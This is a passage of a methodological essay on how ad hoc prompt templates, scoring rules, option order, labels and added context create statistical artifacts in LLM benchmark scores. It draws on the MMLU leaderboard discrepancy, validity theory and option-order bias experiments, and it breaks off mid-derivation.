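# Statistical artifacts from ad hoc prompts in evaluations of large language models, and protocols for designing prompts

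## How an LLM evaluation works and what internal validity requires

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. To measure how well a model does something, researchers give it a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, score its outputs and average the scores. The items go into a prompt template, which is the wording and layout that stays the same from item to item. Developers quote the averages when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models and to test hypotheses about how models behave. The averages depend on the model, but also on how the questions are worded and laid out and how the answers are scored. Those choices can produce differences unrelated to what the researcher set out to study.

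A case from 2023 shows how large such differences could get. It concerned MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test with four options per question and 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used MMLU in a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, scored well below the figures in its developers' own paper. The company's staff then ran three existing programs for the test on the same models, as they recount in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. One program followed the code of the Berkeley team that made MMLU. Another was part of HELM, a Stanford evaluation suite. The leaderboard itself relied on the harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory (a harness is the software that builds prompts, calls the model and collects its outputs). The scores, in percent,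 came out as follows for five of the eight models:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scored almost eight points higher than Falcon-40B with the original code but almost four points lower with the EleutherAI harness. GPT-NeoX-20B did about as well as blind guessing with two of the programs and seven points better with the harness, so no fixed correction would convert one program's scores into another's.

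The programs differed slightly in prompt wording and considerably in scoring. Because Hugging Face compared whole programs, its table cannot show how much of the gap in scores came from each difference. A complaint on the leaderboard's forum, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, had attributed the gap to the harness's tokenization instead. Contributors soon rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began to rescore its models. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found published MMLU scores hard to compare and introduced a leaderboard with public, standardized prompts.

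Discrepancies that large are probably not typical today. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a newer type of language model, rescored four other teams' models with its own code. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference from the published score was about two points, though two coding tests differed by roughly 13. Large gaps still occur with agents, which are models that work through a task with tools. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Wording accounts for only part of that gap, since a harness also manages the tools and controls when the agent stops. But the same paper notes that researchers report advances of two to four points as meaningful, so even a two-point discrepancy matters.

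### One item, from template to average

Hugging Face reproduces an MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The first of its four options, transport by proteins called GLUT4, is correct.

Whoever writes the evaluation has to decide what text surrounds this question. The original MMLU code opens the prompt with a sentence announcing multiple-choice questions on a named subject. The EleutherAI harness of early 2023 left that sentence out and put the word "Choices" above the options. All three programs labelled the options A to D, though numbers would also have worked, and ended the prompt with the word "Answer". The writer also chooses the order of the options and any instructions, such as to reply with a single letter.

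Evaluators often put solved examples, usually five for MMLU, before the test question to show the model the expected form of answer. Someone has to choose the examples and their order, and the order alone can greatly change the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and was lowest when the examples kept their order from the source. Because the test covered only five orders and one small model, it is weak evidence of the effect's typical size.

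The program then sends the text to the model. For a chat model, it first adds markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, and it may put a system prompt (standing instructions) at the front. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The settings of the call determine how much chance enters the selection of each token (the temperature), how many tokens the model may produce, and whether it may reason at length before it answers. Verma varied only the length limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, which every response reached, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

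Next the program has to turn the model's output into an answer. The original MMLU code compares only the probabilities of the four letters and picks the highest. HELM requires the model to generate the correct letter as text. The old EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, including both letter and wording. These rules can score the same output probabilities differently. In Hugging Face's illustration, the most likely next word is "Zygote", which is not an option, but the correct letter is the most likely of the four, so the original code counts the answer as correct and HELM counts it as wrong. Free-form answers leave even more room for disagreement. Verma applied three plausible rules for finding the final number to the same saved set of Qwen3-8B's mathematics solutions, and the scores were 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

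Finally, the program scores each item 1 or 0 and averages the scores. Here too, someone decides whether to weight every question equally or every subject equally.

Every evaluation requires these choices, and most of them have several defensible answers. A choice is ad hoc when one person makes it for the occasion, without a stated procedure that would lead somebody else to the same result. An ad hoc template may be good, but readers cannot tell what scores other reasonable templates would have given, or whether its author tried and discarded any of them. Accepting a package's default does not help much, because the default was once somebody's ad hoc choice too.

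### Internal validity and its neighbours

Experimental psychologists and educational researchers developed the vocabulary for this problem long before language models existed. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, defined internal validity by asking whether the treatment made a difference in this specific experiment. They called it the minimum without which an experiment is uninterpretable. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*, defined it more exactly. When a presumed treatment A and a presumed outcome B vary together, internal validity is the validity of the inference that A caused the change in B, in the form in which the researcher manipulated and measured them.

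In an LLM evaluation, A is usually the model or a condition such as a persona in the prompt, and B is the score. Hugging Face imagines a team that trains a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, scores it at 48.8% with the harness, reads 63.7% in the literature, and concludes that the training went wrong. The whole difference comes from the evaluation program, which changed along with the model. A factor that varies together with the one under study and could account for the result is called a confound. Campbell and Stanley list a related problem called "instrumentation", which is a change in the measuring instrument or the scorers between two measurements. The rewriting of the harness's MMLU code was such a change, so leaderboard scores from before and after it come from different instruments.

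Two points from Shadish and colleagues also apply to LLM evaluations. First, validity is a property of inferences, not of a test or prompt by itself. The 2023 harness scores support the inference that LLaMA-65B did worse than Falcon-40B under that program, but not that it knew less. Second, an experiment tests its treatment as a whole. A researcher who adds a persona to a prompt also makes the prompt longer and moves the question further down, so the result reflects the combined effect of all three changes.

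Three other kinds of validity are easy to confuse with this one, and prompts can damage each of them.

Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether A and B vary together, and how strongly. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on LLMs, gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 completions from one model under one prompt as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

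Construct validity requires that the names researchers give to what they manipulated and measured be accurate. Suppose a prompt says that everyone agrees with some claim and then asks the model for its view. If this makes the model agree more often, the prompt has a real effect, which the experimenter may report as conformity. Lin objects that the prompt may simply raise the probability of words that tend to follow talk of agreement, without anything resembling a wish to belong.

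External validity concerns whether a causal relation holds for other models, tasks, settings and wordings. Lin recounts a study of moral dilemmas in which GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives. Oh and Demberg (2025) later replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' moral preferences reversed. A finding like the original study's may be sound for one wording but provide almost no evidence about another.

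A cultural comparison by Li and Qi (2025), another of Lin's examples, lacks internal validity. Li and Qi addressed simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and simulated American subjects in English. Any difference between the groups could come from the cultural identity or from the language of the prompt, and no amount of data from this design would separate the two. Testing each identity in both languages would separate them.

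A possible confound may not have affected the result. Shadish and colleagues recommend asking how it would work in the case at hand, whether there is reason to think it plausible, and whether it would push the result in the same direction as the observed effect. For example, if long prompts lower accuracy and the condition with the longer prompt scored higher, prompt length cannot explain the advantage.

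### Random error, systematic error and the confidence interval

A statistical artifact is a pattern in the results that comes from how something is measured rather than from the thing itself. In their chapter on validity, Shadish and colleagues give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to subtle cues from people about when to start and stop. Giving Hans more problems would not have exposed the mistake, because he would presumably have kept getting them right with the same people present. Lin calls the LLM counterpart a "measurement phantom", a regularity in a model's output that researchers mistake for a psychological phenomenon.

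The example turns on the distinction between two kinds of error. One can think of a measured score as a sum:

measured score = target score + shift due to the prompt + chance

The target score is the quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate, such as average accuracy over a defined set of prompts, which requires a rule for which prompts to include. Random error arises because another sample of items would have been slightly easier or harder, and because a model may answer differently on a second run. It raises the score as often as it lowers it, and averaging over more items reduces it. The shift due to the prompt is systematic error. With a single template, it is present in every run, and adding more items does not reduce it.

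The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an average. For a proportion p of correct answers on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If one repeatedly drew new items and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score the model would get on the whole pool of such items under the same prompt.

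Verma scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. A conventional set-up gave 75.8%, for which the formula yields a standard error of 1.35 points and an interval from 73.1% to 78.5%. Two other sensible set-ups gave 75.2% and 77.2%. In the fourth, the program looked for the answer letter in the first position after a chat template, where this model did not reliably put it. The score was 21.1%, with an interval from about 18.6% to 23.6%. Both intervals are narrow and arithmetically correct, but they lie about fifty points apart. Chance in the selection of questions cannot explain the gap, because all four set-ups used the same questions. A naive confidence interval is one that, like these, counts the variation between items or reruns but treats the prompt as fixed.

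Whether the prompt's contribution is systematic depends on what the evaluator holds constant. An evaluator who uses many templates can measure part of the shift as variation between templates (a variance component) and average over it. As Lin notes, averaging helps only to the extent that the formats' effects cancel out. If every template lowers the score, the average will be too low as well.

### How a prompt can mislead

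A prompt can produce an artifact because it favours some answers over others, because it favours one model or condition over another, or because somebody picked it for the result it gave.

A model favours an answer when it tends to choose, say, the first option regardless of its content. On the glucose item, where the correct answer is listed first, this tendency would earn the model a point regardless of what it knows about biology, but the model would lose that point if the correct answer were listed last. The effect may largely cancel out in a comparison of two conditions with identical layout, but it distorts any statement about how often the model gives a particular answer.

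A prompt that favours one model or condition biases the comparison. The MMLU table shows this effect for whole programs, which helped GPT-NeoX-20B and hurt LLaMA-65B. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested small changes to the input, such as typos, stray spaces and paraphrases, on models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. Few evaluators would put typos into a template on purpose, so this is not the rate for sensible templates, but the result does mean that giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

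Selection is a different problem because the prompt itself may have no flaw. A researcher tries several wordings, finds one that produces the expected effect, and reports only that one. Shadish and colleagues call the general practice fishing and calculate how it inflates false positives. When there is no effect, a test with the usual 5% threshold gives a false positive one time in twenty. Across twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Twenty wordings of the same items are not independent, so the true figure for prompts will usually be lower, but a reader who sees only the published prompt cannot work out how much lower.

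## Which prompts count as equivalent, and which score the study is after

The shift due to the prompt is a distance from the target score, so its size is undefined until the evaluator chooses a target. The evaluator has to decide which prompts are admissible, meaning which ones the study's conclusion should cover, and how to reduce the scores under those prompts to a single number. If Sᵢ is the share of items that a model answers correctly with template i, the target is a summary of the Sᵢ over the admissible set, such as their average or minimum.

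An evaluator who uses one template and reports one score usually hasn't said which prompts count as equivalent or which score the study is meant to estimate. The choice of prompt adds no error if the conclusion covers only that template, but the score may be several points off if the template stands in for every reasonable way of asking.

### Two rules for equivalence

Evaluators usually want to use only equivalent prompts, which pose the same task and so should produce the same score. They have to judge equivalence without looking at the scores, because if two prompts counted as equivalent only when a model did equally well on both, prompt sensitivity would be zero by definition.

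Brittlebench counts a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. Romanou and colleagues had an LLM judge (a language model prompted to assess text) check 100 examples of each type of change on each test. For the four types most likely to damage a question, three expert annotators also labelled 35 examples per test: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. Some types may do more damage than this average suggests, because it pools the risky changes with ones like an extra line break, which can hardly alter meaning. But damage in 0.2% of cases could lower average accuracy by only 0.2 points, and typos and spacing changes lowered it by several points.

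*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) defines equivalence by procedure. Prompt variants must share the task, the content inserted into the template, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode, which leaves little to vary except the phrasing of the instructions. The inserted content is most naturally the item itself, so a variant could reword the request to choose an option but not the question about glucose. Brittlebench, by contrast, adds typos to the question itself and uses GPT-4o to paraphrase it.

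The two rules often classify hard cases differently. In the table below, the answer rule's classifications of typos and personas come from Romanou and colleagues, and the rest follow from the wording of the rules.

| Change to the prompt | Rule about the answer | Rule about the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in the question | Equivalent | Not equivalent, since the inserted text changes |
| Persona before the question | Equivalent | Equivalent only if the persona leaves the task alone |
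| No instruction to reply with a letter | Equivalent, on a literal reading | Not equivalent, since the answer format changes |
| Options removed from a multiple-choice question | Equivalent only if the question makes sense without them | Not equivalent |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Equivalent, if the item has a correct answer | Depends on whether the sentence is part of the inserted content |

The dispute over typos is about difficulty. Nobody thinks that a misspelt word changes the right answer, but a person might also do worse on a page full of misspellings, so it is not obvious that the clean and misspelt versions should earn the same score. Whether a drop caused by typos is an artifact depends largely on the study's purpose. In a test of biology knowledge, it is. But a developer who wants to know how a chatbot will cope with hurried customers should count the drop as part of the result,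 because the clean version doesn't represent what those customers write. So a prompt that is equivalent to the original may belong in the admissible set for one study but not for another.

A persona is harmless as long as the item has a correct answer and the persona gives the model no reason to avoid it. Telling a model that it is a teacher does not change the solution to an arithmetic problem. If the persona is a six-year-old child, the solution is still the same, but a model that plays the part well will get a hard problem wrong. The evaluator then has to decide whether the task is to solve the problem or to answer as the child would, and the rule about the answer does not settle that. In a study of how personas affect models, prompts with and without a persona are not variants of each other, because the persona is the factor under study.

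Removing the answer options changes the task. Without them, a model could answer the glucose question with "by facilitated diffusion", which is right but does not match the listed answer about GLUT4. Questions that begin "Which of the following" become unanswerable. Even when a question still works and has the same answer, blind guessing no longer earns 25%, and the model can no longer work by elimination. The rule about the answer therefore counts some prompts as equivalent even though they should not be expected to produce equal scores. Messing's rule excludes those pairs, but it limits the result to multiple-choice MMLU rather than knowledge of its subjects however one asks.

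### The variant that Messing left out

The missing answer-format instruction has the largest documented effect on a conclusion of any of these cases, though it looks the most trivial. Messing tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with several rewordings of the instructions. Four variants scored between 83.9% and 85.3%. Messing then divided up the variance of the mean, which is how much the average score would vary if one repeated the study with different questions, wordings and runs. The terms that involve the prompt made up 2.7% of this variance, so on this evidence wording hardly matters.

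A fifth variant lacked the instruction to reply with the answer letter, and some of the replies to it hit the length limit before giving a letter. (In one version of the paper the limit is 16 tokens, since the expected reply is a single letter or number.) The variant has a different answer format, so under Messing's rule it is not equivalent to the other four, and the main analysis excludes it. According to a footnote, if one keeps the variant and marks the cut-off replies wrong, the prompt terms make up 70% of the variance of the mean.

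When the prompt terms make up 2.7% of the total variance, they are about 0.03 times as large as all the other terms together, and at 70% they are 2.3 times as large. If the other terms stayed the same, this increase would more than triple the total variance and multiply the standard error by 1.8. One low score can cause such an increase because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. For example, if four templates have scores evenly spread from 83.9% to 85.3%, adding a hypothetical fifth with a score of 60% raises the standard deviation among templates from about 0.6 points to 11.

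Both percentages are correct, but they describe different sets of prompts. The 2.7% measures how much scores vary among prompts that all ask for a letter. The 70% comes from a set in which one prompt does not ask for a letter, though the program still expects one within a few tokens. The 70% is weak evidence of whether the models understood the reworded question, because it results from a missing instruction, a short length limit and a decision to count unfinished replies as wrong. A longer limit would probably reduce it a great deal, judging by the effect of the length limit in Verma's mathematics test. Dropping the unfinished replies would give a third figure, but not necessarily a better one, because the questions that draw a model into a long explanation may well be harder than the rest.

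The exclusion is right for someone measuring the models' knowledge, but it removes the failure that matters to a company whose staff write their own prompts and whose software reads the first letter of each reply. Messing reports both figures, so readers can choose between them. Given only the 2.7%, they would have mistaken a result about four carefully matched prompts for one about prompts in general.

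### Context that should be irrelevant

Both rules are hardest to apply when someone adds text that is logically irrelevant to the question. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested this with 360 sentences that each mention two people. In one, a mechanic calls to tell a customer that ____ has completed the repair. The blank can only refer to the mechanic, and nothing reveals the mechanic's gender. The model has to choose a masculine or a feminine pronoun. Half the runs listed the masculine option first, and half listed the feminine option first.

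Kumar and colleagues gave the models each sentence in five settings. In one, the sentence stood alone. In two others, it followed a related sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer that the customer's car will be ready in the morning. These two settings differ only in the pronoun for the customer, which is "his" in one and "her" in the other. In the remaining two, it followed an unrelated sentence without pronouns.

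All five models were more likely to call the mechanic "she" if the customer was "her". A masculine pronoun for the customer had the opposite effect in most models, though generally a smaller one. The unrelated sentences changed the answers less than the related ones did in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. So most of the effect does not come merely from adding a sentence to the prompt.

The context also changed what an evaluator would conclude about bias. When the sentence stood alone, the pronouns chosen by four of the five models correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role is. When a related sentence came first, the correlation disappeared in nearly every case, though Llama kept a weaker one in the masculine setting. A researcher who used only isolated sentences would report that these models follow gender stereotypes, while one who used only sentences from a longer passage would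 report that they mostly copy the gender of whoever else is in the scene.

An evaluator could estimate the effect of context and subtract it if context only raised or lowered a stable tendency. Kumar and colleagues checked whether this is the case with a method called Contextuality-by-Default. The method allows for every direct effect of context on each single answer, including repetition of the earlier pronoun, and then tests whether a common set of hidden factors could explain what remains. The 360 sentences form 180 pairs, and in 19% to 52% of the pairs, depending on the model, no such set could. They conclude that in those cases the bias arises anew in each context rather than being a fixed quantity.

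The study's limits weaken that conclusion somewhat. The percentages count a pair if it shows the dependence in either order of the two options, and the order matters a lot. For OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B, more than a quarter of pairs showed the dependence with the masculine option first, and only 3% with the feminine option first. All five models are small by current standards, and four ran in compressed form. The study also had no human baseline, so people's answers may shift in the same way. The missing baseline is the biggest problem for using the study to decide which prompts count as equivalent. If people's answers do shift, the customer's gender would still not be evidence about the mechanic's, but it would be harder to assume that a competent reader gives the same answer in every setting. That assumption is part of the reason the prompts look equivalent.

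The sentences also have no correct answer, so the rule used for Brittlebench does not apply to them as it stands. For such items, which include most questions about opinions and values, an equivalence rule must require the whole distribution of answers to stay the same. For example, "she" must remain as frequent as before.

### From many scores to one

In an invented example, the evaluator has settled on five admissible templates. With these, Model A scores 65, 78, 84, 86 and 88%, and Model B scores 82, 80, 83, 81 and 79%. The choice of summary statistic can decide which model looks better.

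| Summary | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | What score should one expect from a template picked at random? | 80.2 | 81.0 |
| Median | What does a middling template give? | 84 | 81 |
| Lowest score | How badly can the choice of template turn out? | 65 | 79 |
| Second template, as the agreed standard | How do the models compare under one fixed condition? | 78 | 80 |
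| Best template for each model | What can each model do with a prompt that suits it? | 88 | 83 |

The average score is the natural target for anyone who treats the prompts in a study as a sample. Messing treats them this way because a benchmark's makers could have worded the prompts differently, and argues that the target should therefore average over the alternative wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues (2023) also proposed comparing models by summary statistics such as the average. An average uses all the data, and researchers can give more weight to the kinds of prompt that people use more often.

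Nobody has a list of all reasonable prompts from which to draw a sample, so researchers often ask a language model to paraphrase a first draft, as Messing did. Messing warns that such paraphrases may resemble one another more than prompts written by different researchers would, and therefore calls the resulting estimate of prompt sensitivity a lower bound. A researcher who started from a different draft might get a different average. This dependence on the writer is a good reason to describe how the prompts were produced, but not to go back to a single template, which depends even more on who wrote it.

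An average can also fail to represent any actual result. Messing gives an example in which three LLM judges, rather than prompts, disagreed when comparing pairs of replies. One judge picked the first reply 5–15% of the time, another 22–34%, and the third 55–71%. Messing argues that the overall mean of 34% is an average of incompatible answers, not a consensus. If templates fall into groups like this, each group's score is more informative than the overall mean.

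Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, prefer to describe the whole distribution of scores by its quantiles. The 95% quantile is the lowest score that at least 95% of the templates do not exceed. With 100 templates and no ties, it is the sixth-best score. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert in writing prompts could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user with no such skill might get. (Running 100 templates in full is expensive, and most of their paper is about estimating the quantiles from fewer runs.)

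One defective template barely changes the median. In the invented example, Model A loses the lead on the average because of its 65% score, but keeps it on the median. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the bad template is a mistake nobody would repeat or a prompt that one user in five will type.

Reading the 95% quantile as an expert's score is only an interpretation. Experts look at the model's replies, revise the prompt and add examples, so they may end up with something better than any template in the set. They might also do worse, since even a careful expert wouldn't necessarily find the sixth-best of 100 templates without testing them. The quantile is still a useful measure of how well a model does under favourable but not unique conditions, and it depends less on a single unusually good template than the maximum does. An evaluator who wants to make claims about experts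 could ask some to write prompts and see where the scores fall in the distribution.

The same objection applies in reverse to low quantiles. A score in the bottom 5% of templates is not the score of a user in the bottom 5% of skill, since an unskilled user will sometimes write a good prompt by accident and can try again after a useless reply. The minimum score also can fall but never rise as the evaluator adds templates, and a determined evaluator can always find a worse prompt, as the variant without the letter instruction suggests. The worst case therefore depends mostly on which prompts the evaluator admits. Evaluators can address this problem by deciding which prompts users could plausibly send before looking at scores. The worst case may still be the right target for safety questions. If one wording in a hundred gets a model to give dangerous instructions, an average of 99% safe replies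 offers little protection, because a malicious user can keep trying different wordings until one works.

A worst case over templates is also different from a worst case over items. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two templates. If it misses different questions under each, its lower score is still 80%, but it answers only 60 questions correctly under both. The 60% figure suits applications where every answer has to stay correct when the prompt is reworded.

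The reasons for agreeing on one standard prompt are mostly practical. It needs only one run per model, anyone can repeat it, and no developer can choose a flattering template. OLMES, a published standard for evaluating language models, follows this approach, as does Stanford's MMLU leaderboard. However, a standard prompt can consistently favor the same models. As Maia Polo and colleagues note, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that a template's performance on one model correlates only weakly with its performance on another, so any standard template will suit some models better than others. A standard does make scores comparable under a stated condition, and readers who remember the condition are not misled, but rankings tend to be quoted without it. A standard would be easier to defend if its makers published, for a few models, how much the ranking changes with other templates.

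Using the best prompt for each model is fair in the sense that every model gets the chance to show what it can do. This score suits a buyer who will tune the prompt, or an evaluator who needs to know whether a model has a dangerous ability. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed an efficient way to search for the best template for a given application. But the score depends on how thoroughly someone searched. If a developer tries 200 prompts on its own model and three on a competitor's, the comparison partly reflects the difference in search effort. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. Evaluators can address both problems by giving each model the same search budget and scoring the winning prompt on items not used in the search. Equal budgets are still not perfectly fair if the search starts from prompts written for one of the models.

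### Is any prompt neutral?

It is tempting to avoid these choices by looking for a prompt that simply lets the model show its ability. The argument that no such prompt exists has four premises:

1. A model produces a score only in response to some prompt.
2. The task does not determine every detail of the prompt, such as the order of the options or whether anything comes before the question.
3. Some of these details change the score, and by different amounts for different models.
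4. There is no measure of the model's ability, independent of all prompts, that would show which version leaves it undistorted.

Every score therefore seems to depend partly on choices the evaluator makes that are not part of the task. Some people would go further and call results from a single prompt invalid.

Evaluation results depend on the prompt, and its details are open to choice. Stripping the prompt down to the question alone does not seem to solve this problem. In the study of pronouns, Kumar and colleagues found stereotypes when they used a bare sentence, but these mostly disappeared after one related sentence. A prompt with nothing added is one more condition, and it is not typical for a model that people use in long conversations.

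Whether the details of a prompt change scores varies from case to case and has to be tested. The highest and lowest scores among Messing's four matched variants differed by 1.4 points. If a study can show gaps that small across a set of prompts its readers care about, the lack of a neutral prompt matters little in practice, except when comparing models whose scores are only a point or two apart.

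The fourth premise is true but easy to overstate. Even if no prompt is neutral, some are worse than others, and an evaluator can recognise a bad one without direct access to the model's ability. For example, replies that stop before the answer show that something went wrong, even if the evaluator doesn't know what the model's true score should have been.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that single-prompt results are invalid. That conclusion needs a fifth premise, that a result is valid only if it would hold under every admissible prompt. Few measurements in any field would pass that test. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain, but the sea-level figure is still valid for the pressure at which it was measured. Similarly, a score from one template can support a claim about that template, but a claim about the model's knowledge needs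 evidence from other templates or a reason to think they would give similar scores.

A conditional score is less useful than a conditional boiling point, even when both are correct. Physicists can calculate the boiling point of water at another pressure, but nobody can yet calculate what a model would score with another template. The MMLU results from 2023 suggest that no fixed correction would work.

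Solving a hard problem with one prompt is enough to show that a model can solve it, provided the prompt gives no hint of the solution and a lucky guess is unlikely. Failures with other wordings do not refute this. But a failure with one prompt is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model might succeed with another.

Kumar and colleagues argue that if many biases arise anew in each context, evaluators may have to test each context separately, and that it is unclear whether anyone could do that at scale. This does not make a result from one context invalid, but it limits who can use it. A company that sends every customer's question through the same template can get the score it needs by testing with that template. The makers of a public leaderboard have a harder task, because most of their readers will use prompts the makers have never seen.

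## Biases from option order, labels and framing

A task leaves open the order and labels of its answer options. Early work on order effects studied the solved examples in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were common among the examples or appeared near the end of them. Lu and colleagues (2022) showed that reordering the same examples could change accuracy from near-record to the level of guessing. Later work studied the options themselves. As Hanna and Feng recount in *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) found that reordering the options changes scores substantially, and Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that removing the option labels reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy.

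In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) thought this literature was too narrow because it studied order and labels separately. They varied several features of a prompt at once, on a task with no answer key.

### One question asked in 32 ways

Each question showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three sets of five countries, and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. Brucks and Toubia varied five features, each with two settings:

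- the labels were letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *)
- the last two labels came in the usual order or swapped (A, C, B)
- the last two sets came in one order or the other
- the question asked which set was closer or which was farther
- the prompt asked for an answer alone or for an answer with an explanation

A full factorial design tests every combination, here 2⁵ = 32 prompts. Running each prompt on 180 triplets of sets, 30 from each of six categories, took 5,760 calls. GPT-4 failed to complete the task in 313 calls, leaving 5,447 answers.

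GPT-4 chose the first of the two options 63.21% of the time. When the labels were letters, it chose B over C 74.27% of the time. (One passage of the article gives 63.21% for B as well, but that is the first-option rate, apparently printed by mistake. The article's own breakdowns for B average about 74%, and Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), a press release on the study, also gives 74%.)

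Using symbols as labels nearly removed the label bias (GPT-4 chose % over * 54.16% of the time) but made the order bias much worse. GPT-4 chose the first option 53.55% of the time with letters and 73.35% with symbols. The averages for letters imply that GPT-4 chose B about 78% of the time when it came first and about 71% when it came second, so the press release's headline is misleading for prompts with lettered options, where the label mattered far more than the position. Brucks and Toubia suggest that GPT-4 favours common tokens such as B and relies more on order when the labels are unfamiliar, but they did not test this explanation.

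The wording of the request changed both biases:

| Request | First option chosen | B chosen over C |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.87% | 78.76% |
| Answer with an explanation | 58.28% | 69.50% |
| Which set is closer? | 70.36% | 79.68% |
| Which set is farther? | 56.37% | 68.60% |

"Closer" and "farther" are two framings of the same judgement, because with only two candidate sets, identifying the closer one also identifies the farther one. A consistent respondent would switch its answer when the framing changes. Brucks and Toubia offer two possible reasons why the biases are stronger with "closer". The model may mix the label and position into the judgement, since B is closer to A in the alphabet and the first option is closer on the page, or it may handle a familiar question less thoroughly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

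The biases were strongest when they all favored the same option. With labels in the order A, B, C and the question "which is closer", GPT-4 chose B, which was also the first option, 91.67% of the time. Most people would probably use this layout by default. Meta's Llama 3.1 was most biased when the labels were symbols, choosing %, again the first option, 99.44% of the time when asked which set was closer.

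Llama 3.1 chose the option labeled "B" in 76.70% of cases and the option labeled "%" in 76.73%, so the symbols that reduced GPT-4's label bias did not reduce Llama's. Asking for an explanation reduced the order bias in GPT-4 but increased it in GPT-3. Evaluators therefore have no reason to expect that a layout with little bias for one model will have little bias for another.

### Why no answer key is needed

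The design can detect order bias even though nobody knows which of two random sets of countries is really closer to a third. Each set appears first in half the prompts and carries each label equally often. A model that responds only to the sets' contents will choose the same set every time, so it will choose the first option in exactly half the prompts. Any other rate must come from the order or from something that interacts with it.

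A single prompt can also be checked for bias, because Brucks and Toubia drew the items at random from a list for each category. Set 2 is therefore as likely as Set 3 to be the closer one, and over 180 triplets an unbiased model should choose it about half the time, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. With the most biased prompts, the model chose Set 2 every time.

These are errors in the overall pattern, and an individual answer may be reasonable. Two random sets will often be about equally close to the first, so a model that has to pick one must break the tie somehow. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had small models such as GPT-5.4 mini judge pairs of texts, found position bias mostly when the texts were close in quality. The 63% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often order would decide a question with a clear answer. It is more relevant to research on tastes, opinions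 and similarity, where near-ties are common and repeatedly breaking them in the same direction can look like a preference.

### Telling the model that the order is random

People often list the more important thing first, so a model might treat order as information. If it does, telling it that the order is arbitrary should reduce the bias. Brucks and Toubia tested this in their second study, using single words instead of sets of five items. They labelled the options only with letters, asked only which item was closer, and never asked for an explanation. A third of the prompts included a statement that the order and labels had been randomised, a third included a statement that the user had chosen them, and a third included neither. They ran 12 prompts for each of 5,400 triplets, a total of 64,800 calls.

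The statement about the order made almost no difference to GPT-4. Its first-option rate was 63.82% when the prompt described the order as random and 65.00% when it described the order as chosen. Its rate for B varied only from 65.95% to 67.30%. In Llama 3.1, both statements reversed the order bias, so that the model favoured the second item, and made the bias larger.

This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 infers importance from order, but it is not decisive. GPT-4 had to answer without an explanation, and it may have failed to use the statement even if it does treat order as meaningful. In practice, telling the model that the order is irrelevant does not stop order from affecting its answers. Brucks and Toubia note that Zheng and colleagues had found much the same for label bias on questions with correct answers.

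### What averaging cancels

The alternative is counterbalancing, which means presenting each option equally often in each position and under each label. Suppose that a model would choose option X over option Y with probability ½ + d if neither order nor labels had any effect, so that d is its real preference for X. Let b be the advantage of coming first and l the advantage of being called B instead of C. If both advantages are constant, the four arrangements give:

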